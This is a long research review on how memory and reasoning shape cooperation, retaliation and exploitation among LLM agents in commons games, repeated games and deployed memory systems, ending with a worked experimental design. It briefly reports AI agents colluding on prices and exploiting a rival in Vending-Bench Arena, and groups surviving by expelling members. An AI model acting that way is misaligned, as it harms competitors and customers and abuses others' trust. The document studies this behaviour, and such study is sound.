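Letting agents think at length made success 11 times as common but hardly changed how long the average run lasted. All 11 successful groups survived by removing members, which Rehm's measure allows because it counts only starvation as a loss. Agents who could think at length proposed and passed more laws that expelled someone. Giving the group a shared reserve of 100 tons at the start produced the same success rate, 27.5%, but ten of those eleven successful groups kept all five members. An experimenter who reported only the survival rate would miss this difference.

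The effect also varied by model. The success rate rose from 0% to 60% for both GPT-5.4 models, while neither Mistral model succeeded with or without thinking. Qwen 3.5 Flash got much worse, and its average run fell from 10.4 rounds to 2.8. These figures are rough because each model had only five runs.

This result seems to conflict with the experiments in which reasoning reduced contributions to a public good, but the tasks differ. In a one-round public goods game, a contributor who thinks further can only discover that keeping the money pays more. Agents at a shrinking lake have to find a plan that can work, and reasoning may help them find it. Rehm didn't run the thinking condition in the abundant game, where ordinary restraint is enough, so its effect on conservation there is unknown.

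The memory setup was the same in every condition, with agents recording a memory at the end of each round. Rehm lists alternative memory designs among the factors that could change the results.

### Variants that hold memory fixed

Other recent studies change the politics, the relationships or the style of reasoning among the agents who share the lake. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, let agents elect leaders. All agents have the same kind of memory, a dated log of agendas, votes, discussion and reflections, and they reflect at the end of each month. In the published samples, one agent's three key memories for March to May all praise the group's commitment, trust or self-regulation, and none says how much anyone caught or names an offender. An agent that sees only these memories can't tell that a colleague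 has started to take more.

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the visible history fixed and told agents how they related to one another, for example whether they trusted each other. In groups of three, sustainability scores were clearly higher with all-positive than all-negative relations in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, positive relations didn't reliably produce higher scores than stating no relations, and the result depended on the model. In one pair of example runs, the stated relations determined whether the catch was sustainable in the first month, before any agent had done anything to earn or lose trust. A stored note such as "I trust Kate" might have the same effect, even after Kate's behaviour has changed, but this is an inference, because the relations came from the experimenters and not from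 the agents' own notes.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed communication from GovSim and compared two ways of reasoning. In the first, each agent compares its past predictions of the others with what they did, predicts their next moves and responds. In the second, it looks at the current state and its own role and works out how the group should divide the task. Both kinds of agent received the same information, including the others' past actions, but total gain was 207 with the first method and 400 with the second. This suggests that reasoning about the current stock can be more useful than reasoning about other fishers' records. However, agents using the second method are also told to split anything that one can take from the rest, and this strong hint about fair shares may explain part of the difference.

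In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, four agents draw electricity from a shared reserve that partly renews itself. They can't communicate or see what the others have contributed or withdrawn. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve as long as the group's demand didn't exceed the most the reserve could regain in a round. Agents can evidently sustain a resource without a record of who did what, at least when there is enough for everyone.

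When demand was higher than that, all three model families ran the reserve down. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users could have sustained it if they cared enough about later rounds. The agents behaved as if they gave those rounds too little weight. Individual records might have helped them coordinate, or led them to copy the heaviest user, but no condition in the experiment included such records.

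### Direct tests of memory

No published experiment appears to have varied history length, stored notes or reflection on its own in GovSim or a similar renewable commons. Memory's effect on sustainability is therefore mostly inferred from repeated games and from studies that varied something else. Yuan and colleagues came closest. They hid the other agents' past actions and found no significant loss for their preferred method, but that method doesn't rely on those actions. Their paper also covers two benchmarks other than GovSim, so readers would need to check which one the test used before applying its result to a commons.

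Two studies have tested memory directly in similar settings. *The Energy Society* (2026) simulates agents that take on jobs to maintain their energy and shut down when it runs out. When the experimenters removed all information about past rounds, agents chose harder and riskier jobs, and their energy levels varied more. Clashes over the same jobs didn't become much more common, apparently because agents could still coordinate in each round's discussion. Fishers without memory might similarly keep repeating a catch that had already damaged the lake, but the analogy is limited because a job market has no shared stock to deplete.

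In *DPBench* (2026), five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash compete for resources simultaneously and can deadlock, meaning that none of them can proceed. They deadlocked in 90% of runs without memory, 85% when they could see three past steps and 90% when they could see five. Each memory condition had only 20 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for three steps is 64% to 95%. The experiment could easily have missed a sizeable benefit, and the paper does not claim that memory can't help.

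A direct test in GovSim would need a model and scenario where memory could change the outcome. Llama-3-70B never reached a second month without the universalisation sentence, and GPT-4o never lost the fishery, so neither case could show much about memory's effect. Among the 2024 models, GPT-4o in the pollution scenario would have been a better choice, because it survived in two runs out of five. The experimenter could also start every run with a partly depleted stock and an invented record of earlier months, so that all the agents would have a past to respond to in their first decision.

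## Matching the memory setting to deployed agents

An experiment can predict how deployed agents will treat each other only if its agents have roughly the same memory as deployed agents. Developers publish a good deal about the memory of deployed agents, and little of that memory resembles a list of moves and payoffs.

### How agents in use remember

The simplest design keeps the whole history in the prompt. The context window limits how much text a model can take in at once, and the largest windows now hold more than a million tokens. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough for an agent that works for weeks. Work spread over many sessions eventually exceeds any window, the computation needed to process a prompt rises with the square of its length, and models recall facts less reliably from very long prompts.

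Developers therefore add other methods. *Compaction* replaces the older part of the prompt with a summary. *Context editing* deletes old outputs of tools (programs that the agent can call, such as a web search) and leaves the rest of the prompt. Both work within a session. Persistent stores keep information for later sessions. They are either files that the agent edits or databases that software searches, and several agents may share one.

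The table gives the defaults for some current products. The Anthropic sources are *Compaction*, *Memory tool*, *How Claude remembers your project* and the guides to context editing and shared stores. The others are OpenAI's *Memories* and guide to compaction, and Docker's guide for its agents. An API is the interface through which a developer's software uses a model. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents.

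| Product and feature | On by default? | What the agent keeps | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, compaction | No | A summary, once the prompt passes 150,000 tokens | January 2026 |
| OpenAI API, compaction | No | A compressed record, at a threshold the developer sets | Undated |
| Docker Agent, compaction | Yes | A compacted session, at 90% of the context window | Undated |
| Claude API, context editing | No | The last three tool results, once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens | September 2025 |
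| Claude API, memory tool | No | Files that the agent reads and edits | August 2025 |
| Claude Code, auto memory | Yes | The agent's own notes, with the first 200 lines or 25KB loaded every session | Undated |
| Codex, memories | No | Notes that software generates from earlier sessions | Undated |
| Claude Managed Agents, memory stores | No | Files that several agents can share | April 2026 |

Defaults don't show how common each method is, and no public survey appears to count how many production agents use each one. Omri and colleagues compare ten memory systems, but they chose the systems to represent different designs. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a general move from short-lived context windows to persistent storage. Their description fits the documentation but doesn't include what share of agents uses each method.

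Developers add features such as context editing and memory tools to get more work done. In Anthropic's internal test on search tasks, context editing alone improved performance by 29%, and combining it with the memory tool improved performance by 39%. Neither figure measures whether the agents became more trusting or more vengeful.

### What compaction does to a record of a partner

Claude's default instruction for compaction is to summarize whatever would help it continue its task, including "the state, next steps, learnings". The instruction doesn't mention other people or agents, so the summary will include a supplier's broken promise only if the model treats it as useful for the task. A developer can replace the default with, for example, an instruction to record how each supplier behaved.

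Suppose an agent buys supplies by email and each negotiation adds 5,000 tokens to its prompt. The prompt reaches 150,000 tokens after 30 negotiations. These figures are invented and ignore the length of any summary.

| Point in the run | Negotiations visible in full | Negotiations visible only in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the first compaction | 30 | 0 |
| Just after it | 0 | 30 |
| 15 negotiations later | 15 | 30 |
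| Just after the second compaction | 0 | 60, with the oldest 30 summarised twice |

An agent with a fixed window loses one old round each time it gains a new one, whereas the buying agent loses the details of 30 negotiations at once, at a point that depends on how long its emails are. If a supplier cheated it in negotiation 30, the full correspondence could be reduced to half a sentence, or nothing, before the agent next deals with that supplier. No experiment with a fixed history length reproduces this pattern.

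Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer option, in a beta version dated September 2026, that makes the jump smaller by keeping the latest exchanges word for word and summarising only the older ones. An agent with this option has something like a short history plus a summary, which experimenters could easily reproduce in a repeated game.

Ordinary repeated games are too short to trigger compaction. Nearly all of Liu and colleagues' game prompts would fit in 3,072 tokens, about 2% of Claude's default threshold. A deployed agent that only played their prisoner's dilemma would keep a record of all 500 rounds, if it didn't also keep its reasoning. To study compaction, an experimenter has to use longer interactions or trigger it earlier. Claude's automatic threshold can't be set below 50,000 tokens, so in a short game the experimenter would have to use Anthropic's on-demand compaction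 or a separate summariser.

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes compaction. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, the summary option starts by default at 90% of the context window, and first warns a model that has a memory tool to save its notes. That warning gives the agent an extra occasion to interpret events, so an experiment should either include the warning in a control run without compaction or switch it off in both conditions. UK AISI explains that Inspect can also use the developer's own compaction method for OpenAI models and Claude 4.6. Using that method would bring an experiment closer to real use.

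With OpenAI's method, though, the experimenter can't read what the agent kept. OpenAI encrypts the compacted record and describes it as opaque. The experimenter can only find out whether the record still includes a defection by asking the model, as Fontana and colleagues did with their comprehension questions.

According to Anthropic, context editing by default replaces the results of old tool calls with placeholder text but keeps the calls themselves. If an agent made its moves through a tool, its own past moves would stay visible, but the partner's replies and the payoffs would disappear from all but the last three rounds. The agent could still copy its earlier moves, but it would see few of the partner's moves that might lead it to retaliate. Its messages might still mention what the partner did. Nobody appears to have tested this in a social dilemma, although it would take only a small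 change to the usual game log.

### Notes, delays and shared stores

Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context window and loads notes the agent wrote earlier about the same project. The agent decides what to record, and the notes typically cover build commands, debugging and the user's preferences. If the notes exceed the loading limit, the agent has to open more files to read the rest. The user can edit or delete the notes.

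The memory tool gives a developer's own agent a similar set of files. When the tool is present, Anthropic's software adds an instruction to check the memory directory first, record progress, and assume that the context could disappear at any moment. These agents get far more encouragement to take notes than GovSim's fishers do, but the notes are about the job. An agent might also record that another agent had cheated it, depending on the model and on what the developer asks for.

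Notes may also be late or missing. Codex turns a session into notes only after the session has been idle for a while, and it skips short sessions. An agent that was cheated in a brief exchange might never record it, and one that was cheated an hour ago might start its next session without the note. The user can also exclude sessions that used web search or other outside tools, which are the ones most likely to involve strangers. Omri and colleagues note that if writing memories takes longer than the gap between sessions, the system must either make the agent wait or let it work from stale information. In nearly every repeated game, by contrast, an agent sees the result of the last round before it plays the next. An experimenter could withhold the latest results to test tit-for-tat with a delay of several rounds, which is a different strategy from ordinary tit-for-tat.

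Many systems also let outdated memories accumulate. Omri and colleagues find that maintenance is often weak or absent, with no rule for removing old entries. An agent might keep retrieving a complaint about a supplier that improved a year ago.

Memory stores shared among agents differ most from what the experiments tested. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can use at once, with separate read and write permissions, both granted by default. Anthropic's Claude Tag, an assistant for team chat, shares one memory across a workspace's public channels, and anyone in a channel can correct what it remembers there. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, lets agents read shared stores but not write to them, according to its preview documentation.

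When agents can write to a shared store, one agent's judgement becomes evidence for all the others. If it writes "this supplier pads its invoices", every buying agent in the company may start bargaining harder, including those the supplier has always treated fairly. The donors in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment also relied on information about strangers, but software compiled that information and it was always accurate. A note written by an agent can be mistaken, out of date or dishonest. Agents that can exchange files might also build up shared records that nobody designed.

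### Remembering a fact and acting on it

Even a perfect memory store may not change what an agent does. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) gave 16 memory systems a series of conversations that revealed a user's preferences, such as an allergy to pollen. They then ran two tests on each of 1,000 preferences. In the "know" test, they asked about the preference directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). In the "act" test, they set a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it.

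The best systems acted on about two thirds of the preferences they remembered. GPT-4o-mini, with the whole history in its prompt, acted on only 16.3%. The same model acted on 54.6% when it used Mem0, a system that rewrites conversations as short facts and updates or deletes those facts as new ones arrive.

The improvement with Mem0 is a reason not to assume that notes always weaken the influence of the past. A short sentence in a store can lose detail and still affect the next decision more than the full conversation does. For example, a buying agent might retaliate more after reading "supplier B broke an agreement in March" than after reading the original emails. This is an extrapolation, because the evidence involves an allergy rather than a betrayal and comes from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. But it gives experimenters a reason to run both kinds of test on past defections. In a repeated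 game, the agent's next move already serves as the act test.

### Long-running trials

A few trials have left agents in charge of a business for long enough that they needed memory. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had a single agent operate a simulated vending machine over very long runs. The agent could see the last 30,000 tokens of its history and had a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable database. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the context window filled up, so lost history probably wasn't the main cause.

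In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent kept notes because its full history would not fit in the prompt. Staff repeatedly talked it into discounts. When one of them questioned this, the agent announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. In repeated-game terms, the customers were exploiting a partner that kept cooperating. The agent may have lost its decision or remembered it without acting on it, and Feng and colleagues' pair of tests would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

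In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing vending machines and email one another. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price agreement with its rivals and had sold stock at a large mark-up to one that was running short. This is collusion and hard bargaining in a much richer setting than a payoff matrix. But it is weak evidence about memory, because agents can agree on a price in a few emails and need to remember only the last one. Rerunning the market with the agents' notes blanked, as Fish and colleagues did with their single seller, would show whether the agreement lasts without the notes.

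### Comparing laboratory and deployed settings

The verdicts in the table are about how closely each memory setting resembles that of deployed agents. A setting that matches poorly may still be the right one for a different question.

| Laboratory setting | Nearest deployed counterpart | Main differences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | A new session without memory files | A deployed agent can usually consult documents or a database | Good match for first meetings; poor for continuing relationships, where some record normally exists |
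| Fixed recent window | Context editing | Clearing starts only in long sessions, and the agent's own actions stay visible | Partial match, because some trace of older events usually survives |
| 80-round verbatim ledger | A long session before compaction, or a table of past orders | Real exchanges are longer, more varied and mixed with other work | Partial match, because the amount of memory is realistic but the format rarely is |
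| Self-written notes | Memory files | Deployed agents choose when to write, and mostly write about tasks | Closest match, provided the agents also choose what to record |
| Retrieval | Fact stores such as Mem0, or files opened on demand | Search rules vary, and new memories may arrive late | Good match if the experiment copies a real system's rules |
| Forced reflection | Compaction summaries, or the notes made for Codex | Prompt length or idle time triggers them, and they record progress | Poor match if agents must reflect on one another every round |

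The ledger, the hardest setting to judge, is a reasonable model of an agent that trades through structured records but a poor one of an agent that negotiates in conversation. An agent that queries a database of past orders may well receive 80 uniform rows, with delivery dates and prices, though critics could fairly object that no company shows its purchasing agent 80 lines of A0 and A1. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents, with 100 periods of market data in the prompt, are close to how such a system could work.

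The notes row also depends on whether agents must write about other players. An agent required to write one observation about each player after every game, as Ellawela's were, will build up a file of character assessments, while an agent with a general memory tool may write none. An experimenter can easily check this by giving agents the tool with its standard instruction, letting them play, and counting how many notes mention another player.

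Forced reflection differs from reasoning before an answer. Deployed models often reason before they act, and OpenAI's examples set a reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra. Experiments on current reasoning models therefore need to justify a no-reasoning condition.

### Features that may produce artefacts

A laboratory artefact is a result caused by a feature of the experiment that the agents being modelled would not encounter when deployed. Several common features of experiments could cause one.

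If a prompt describes a repeated game but shows no history, an agent in round 300 may know the rules and the round number but nothing about the previous 299 rounds. A deployed agent can be in a similar position when it takes over dealings with a long-standing supplier and has an empty memory, but it would normally be able to look up old orders or ask. The agent in the game can't do either, so its low cooperation rate may reflect a situation that hardly ever arises in deployment.

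When an agent's history is a uniform list of moves and payoffs, a defection is unmistakable. In deployment, the equivalent of a defection might be a delivery that arrives nine days late with an apology about the weather. Feng and colleagues' results on user preferences suggest how much this difference matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later recalled 99.3% of the preferences that users stated outright, but only 49.0% of those that came up in passing, for example in an email that the user wanted polished. GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 83.7% to 9.1%. Agents that read uniform records may therefore notice, and retaliate for, many more defections than agents that read correspondence. Agents that read correspondence could also be more forgiving, because an ambiguous event may have an innocent explanation. The uniform format may also encourage copying, since the same label appears on line after line.

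An experimenter could test for this by rewriting each round of a saved game as a short email exchange with the same moves and payoffs. If cooperation still falls as the number of exchanges grows, the effect is much more likely to appear in deployed agents. If cooperation falls only when the history is shown as a ledger, the format is probably responsible.

Self-play is more realistic in some markets than in others. A company that runs fifty agents will often run them all on one model, and they will meet constantly. Agents that represent different companies may run on different models and will have different instructions. Copies also tend to open in the same way, so if a pair cooperates from the start, the experiment doesn't test how the model would treat a partner that defects. A model whose cooperation breaks down against its own copy might do well with a more forgiving partner.

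Deployed agents are rarely told the chance that an interaction will continue, whereas Liu and colleagues' prompt puts it at 99%. That number supports the standard argument for cooperating, and it may also help a model recognise a textbook game and give the textbook answer. Real relationships have a less clearly defined end, or a fixed one, such as a contract that ends in December. Agents that know when the end is coming have a reason to defect just before it, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the last of ten rounds. Running the same game with the 99% chance, with nothing said about continuing, and with a renewal date would show how much the result depends on that sentence in the prompt.

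The personalities assigned to Hishiki and colleagues' Gemini agents loosely resemble the instructions developers give deployed agents. Few developers would give a purchasing agent a score for agreeableness, but many will tell it to bargain hard or to keep customers happy. Differences among agents are therefore realistic, and an experiment without any may be too uniform. But a model told that it is disagreeable may simply act out the description, and the memory effect then depends on how many such agents the experimenter included. Instructions taken from plausible jobs would give similar variety with less role-play.

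The last feature is the move the software enters when a model's reply contains no valid one. It is easy to miss because it is set in the code. Suppose the software enters "cooperate", and a model cooperates in 20% of its valid replies regardless of history length. If 1% of replies are invalid with a short history and 15% with a long one, the recorded cooperation rate rises from 21% (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01) to 32% (0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15). Longer memory would appear to promote cooperation, although it only increased the number of invalid replies. Entering "defect" would bias the rate downward instead.

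Deployed software tends to report failures as errors. The memory tool, for example, returns an error message that the agent can read and respond to. An experiment can similarly ask the agent again after a failed reply, and should report how many replies failed in each condition.

### The case for stripped-down experiments

Many experimenters would reply that resemblance to deployment is the wrong standard, because a controlled experiment leaves things out on purpose. Liu and colleagues could replace 78 real rounds with invented ones and keep everything else fixed only because each round was a single line in a standard format. Replacing a year of emails in the same way would change the tone, the length and dozens of facts about the partner, and nobody could say which change had affected the agent's behaviour. The students in Ma and colleagues' study also played an anonymous game unlike anything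 in their daily lives, and the results still showed something about how people use a record of past meetings.

Deployed memory changes quickly. Anthropic's recommended form of compaction changed within about eight months, judging by the dates of the two beta versions. An experiment that copied the January version exactly would already be studying a superseded product. A finding about how models respond to a remembered defection could still apply after several redesigns.

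This argument is right about causes. The ledger is the better tool for learning whether recorded defections or sheer length drives a collapse in cooperation, and adding emails and a note-taking system would only make the cause harder to identify. But the finding that a model defects more when it sees 80 rounds doesn't justify the conclusion that companies should limit their agents' memory. That conclusion assumes that the cause found in the laboratory also operates in deployment, and strongly enough to matter among everything else that a deployed agent sees.

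How safe the assumption is depends on what causes the effect. Distrust of an unreliable partner should carry over to any format that lets agents learn the partner is unreliable, including a one-line note, but copying of repeated labels should vanish in ordinary correspondence. Experiments with memory sanitisation haven't yet separated these two explanations, so the size of the effect in deployed agents is still unknown.

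An experimenter can work on both questions in one project by starting with the bare game and adding realistic features one at a time: first emails in place of the ledger, then compaction or notes in place of the full record, then partners that run on other models. If the effect of memory disappears at one step, the experimenter knows which change removed it. An experimenter who started with the full realistic system would see only that the effect was absent, without knowing why.

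## Planning and judging a memory comparison: a worked example

Suppose a company wants to know whether a longer memory would make its purchasing agent more likely to retaliate against or exploit another company's agent. The invented study below starts with the game alone and leaves emails and real note-taking software for later.

Two agents work for different companies that buy the same scarce component. Each week, an agent orders either what its company needs (cooperates) or more than it needs (defects). The payoffs are the same as in the first section's prisoner's dilemma: 300, 200, 100 and 0 points.

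### The conditions

| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Memory | The last 3 rounds; every round so far; the last 3 rounds plus the agent's own summary of everything earlier |
| Reasoning | Move only; written reasoning, then a move |
| Partner | A copy of the agent; a script that defects once; the same script without the defection |

Crossing these gives 18 conditions. Agents with a summary rewrite it after every round in a separate call, using at most 100 words. They also see the last three rounds in full, so they differ from the short-window agents only in having the summary. Writing a summary is itself a reflection step, so "move only" is a weaker restriction for these agents. They don't reason just before they choose, but they still read their own earlier interpretation. In every condition the software discards the reasoning after each move, so that a longer history doesn't also contain more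 reasoning.

Everything else stays fixed, starting with the prompt's wording. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) added single sentences to a neutral prompt. One of them, "Maximize your own number of points", made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost constantly.

A prompt's layout can matter as much as its content. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave GPT-5.2 the same description of a strategic player as plain prose, a bullet list or a table. Its cooperation rate in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma differed by 76 percentage points between two of these formats. The same change in format shifted another model's rate by one point. The purchasing study therefore uses one layout throughout, then repeats its main comparison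 with a second.

The partner has the same name in every condition and makes no random errors. The two action labels swap meanings in half the runs of each condition. The game lasts 60 rounds, but the prompt says only that another round is likely. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) hides the end of its 30-round games in the same way. This is sensible because GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game when Pal and colleagues announced that there would be exactly ten rounds.

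### One planted defection

The script cooperates in rounds 1 to 40 whatever the agent does, except in round 30, when it defects. From round 41 it copies the agent's previous move. The matching script is identical except that it cooperates in round 30. The two groups of agents face identical partners until round 30, so a difference between the groups in round 31 must come from the planted defection or from chance.

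**Retaliation** = share of agents defecting in round 31 after the planted defection − share defecting in round 31 without it

**Recovery time** = number of rounds after round 30 before the agent starts a run of at least three cooperative moves

**Exploitation** is measured against the partner that never defects first. Every defection against it in rounds 1 to 40 is unprovoked, and each one puts the agent 300 points further ahead. An agent that defects in 4 of those 40 rounds therefore scores an average of 30 points a round more than its partner.

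The moves below are invented.

| Round | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted partner | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| Agent that retaliates once | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | 1 |
| Agent that stops after three rounds | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | C | 3 |
| Agent that never stops | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | None |

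All three agents retaliated, so a retaliation score based on round 31 alone would be the same for all of them, but their recovery times differ. With a three-round window, the planted defection is gone from the prompt by round 34. Short-window agents that consistently return to cooperation in exactly that round are probably doing so because the defection is no longer in the prompt, rather than because they are forgiving.

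The timing of the defection matters too. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, the partner defected in round 1, so GPT-4 had no earlier cooperation to weigh against it. A defection in round 30 gives the full-history agent 29 cooperative moves to consider, while the short-window agent sees only two. Testing an 80-round history the same way would require a defection in round 80 or later.

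*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) planted a defection in round 6 of a game in which players choose numbers and a higher number is more aggressive. The agent answered aggressively, then returned to its cooperative level in round 7. But the experimenters also made the partner unusually generous in round 7, choosing 2.5 when the cooperative level was 3.75, so the result shows recovery after a concession. An agent might take longer to recover if the partner only went back to normal, which is why the purchasing script includes no concession after round 30.

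The script cooperates unconditionally for ten rounds before it starts copying the agent, so that its own behaviour doesn't affect the recovery time. If it copied a tit-for-tat agent straight away, the two would retaliate against each other endlessly.

From round 41, the script copies the agent's moves, which helps to tell a grudge from exploitation. An agent that is still defecting then earns 100 points a round if it continues, but would soon earn 200 if it cooperated. If it returns to cooperation at this point, it was probably exploiting its partner, although a few rounds of mutual defection could also prompt some models with a grudge to try cooperating again.

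Some agents will already be defecting before round 30. The experimenter should keep their runs in the comparison and report how many such runs there are, because memory may have caused the early defection. Dropping them would leave only the most cooperative agents in the conditions where early defection is most common.

If full-history agents defect more than the others in round 31 when a defection was planted, but no more than the others when none was, the longer memory has increased retaliation. If they defect more against the partner that never defects first, it has increased exploitation, perhaps because a full record makes it obvious that this partner never punishes. The pairs of identical agents then show the combined effect of these tendencies when both sides can respond.

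### Asking for responses and estimating them from play

An experimenter can also ask a model what it would do after each possible outcome, without running a game. Pal and colleagues did this with five models. Each prompt described the previous round, labelled the options L and R, and asked for one letter with no explanation. They sent each version of the prompt 50 times. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50. The last column, calculated from those answers, gives the average number of defections that would follow one planted defection if the partner cooperated from then on.

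| Model | After mutual cooperation | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | Expected defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | Never stops |

GPT-5 always responds to the planted defection by defecting. After a round in which only it defected, it cooperates with a probability of 27/50, so it defects 50/27, or about 1.9, times on average before it stops. Gemini's figure is based on a single cooperative answer, so it is too imprecise to report as much more than "many" defections.

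Four of the five models have a retaliation score of exactly 1, yet the expected length of their feuds ranges from one round to the rest of the game. The lengths differ because the models respond differently to their own defection, which the retaliation score doesn't measure.

Pal and colleagues also showed the models two past rounds. With one visible round, Claude had always cooperated after mutual cooperation. With two, it defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. This is a small, direct example of extra memory prolonging retaliation. The other four models cooperated fully after mutual cooperation, whatever had happened earlier.

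Similarly, in *From Apology to Action* (2026), the experimenters set the outcome of the previous round and record what the agent does next.

Pal and colleagues contrast this method, which elicits responses, with earlier work that describes how particular games turned out. Responses can also be estimated from play by counting how often an agent cooperates after each outcome. *SODE* (2026) uses the conditional cooperation drop, which is the chance that an agent cooperates after both players cooperated, minus the chance that it cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected. Unlike the retaliation formula used for the feuding pair, this measure leaves out rounds that follow the agent's own defection, so it doesn't understate a permanent grudge.

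Counting works only if play produces the situation of interest, and it may never do so. Pal and colleagues told their models that a game would last at least ten rounds, then had them play each other for ten. Every model cooperated in every round, so those games could not be used to estimate retaliation. When defections do occur, most come from runs that have already gone badly, so the estimate mixes the agent's response to a defection with the effects of earlier rounds. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) adds that several simple strategies often prescribe the same moves over ten rounds. It therefore reports which strategy an agent's play resembles, without claiming that the agent follows it.

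Elicitation is also limited, because a prompt that describes one round can't show how an agent responds after playing and summarising 30 rounds itself. The planted defection combines features of the two methods, because the agent builds up its own history and the experimenter controls the provocation.

Each run supplies only one move in round 31, which is a noisy measure. The experimenter can also combine the methods by saving the prompt for that round, sending it 20 times and using the share of defections as the run's score. Those 20 answers still count as one run because they share the same history.

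### How many runs

In Liu and colleagues' sweep of history lengths, Llama-4-Scout-17B's results in the public goods game show how little three runs can establish. Average cooperation appeared to fall sharply, from 82.6% with two visible rounds to 45.8% with eighty, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.2 points with two rounds and 24.0 with eighty.

A 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the average by

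t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of runs) = 4.30 × 24.0 ÷ √3 ≈ 60 points.

The multiplier t is 4.30, rather than the 1.96 used for large samples, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The interval runs from −14% to 105%. That covers every possible cooperation rate, including 82.6%, so on these two conditions alone, the fall could be due to chance.

The true interval may be wider still. An entry in the same paper's payoff tables, 199.87 ± 0.19, fits two runs at 200 and one at 199.6, but only if the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by the number of runs instead of by one less, as is usual for a sample. If the cooperation rates were calculated the same way, the usual formula would give a standard deviation of about 29, and the interval would extend 73 points either way.

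The rest of the sweep supports the conclusion better than a comparison of its two ends, which is the weakest evidence in the series. With 40 visible rounds, the same model averaged 57.1% with a standard deviation of 6.0, so the interval extends only about 15 points either way (18 with the correction) and excludes 82.6%. Cooperation also fell at nearly every step between the two ends.

To plan a new study, the experimenter chooses the smallest difference worth detecting. For a conventional test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference,

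runs per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)².

With a standard deviation of 24 and a difference of 20 points, this gives 22.6, so the study needs about 23 runs per condition. A standard deviation of 29 raises the number to about 34. Halving the difference to 10 points quadruples the number of runs.

The figure of 24 is a rough estimate from three runs. If run averages follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 50, the maximum for a rate between 0% and 100%. At 12, six runs might be enough, while at 50 the study would need almost 100. A scripted partner may also reduce the spread, since it can't amplify the agent's early moves. Ten pilot runs per condition would make the calculation much more reliable.

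Testing whether reasoning changes the effect of memory takes more runs than testing the effect of memory alone. The test subtracts one difference from another, which doubles the variance, so detecting a 20-point change takes about 46 runs per condition. A team that can't do that many runs should name one main comparison in advance, such as full history against a short window with reasoning on, and treat the rest as exploratory.

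With 23 runs in each of the 18 conditions, the purchasing study needs about 50,000 calls to the model, including summaries and repeated round-31 prompts. Pal and colleagues made about 40,000. Shorter games allow many more runs for the same number of rounds. Liu and colleagues did three runs of 500 rounds per condition, and those 1,500 rounds would be enough for 25 runs of 60 rounds.

### Why rounds don't count as separate evidence

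Three runs of the public goods game contain 4,500 decisions (3 runs × 500 rounds × 3 players), but those decisions are not independent. If they were, the interval around 45.8% would be about 1.5 points either way, whereas the interval based on runs is 40 times as wide.

As in the rest of the sweep, one early defection can affect every later decision in a run. For this model and game, the standard deviation between runs is 24 points, so a run of 1,500 decisions provides about as much information as four independent decisions. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by running each condition 30 times and treating each run as a single observation.

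The label on a published measure of spread also needs checking. Xie and colleagues report a "relative standard error" of 44.9% for GPT-4o-mini with its basic prompt, but their formula divides the standard deviation by the average. Dividing that result by the square root of the number of runs would give the relative standard error, which is about 26% for three runs. Someone comparing papers by the label alone would think these results were much less certain than others with the same spread.

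### Results that split

In some conditions, some runs reach full cooperation and others collapse. Liu and colleagues ran their fine-tuned Mistral-7B eight times in some conditions of the traveler's dilemma. With 20 visible rounds, its cooperation averaged 74.4%, with a standard deviation of 45.2. They note that up to a quarter of the runs collapsed, so these figures suggest six runs near 99% and two near zero. A company would care whether an agent is fairly cooperative every time or ruins a quarter of its relationships.

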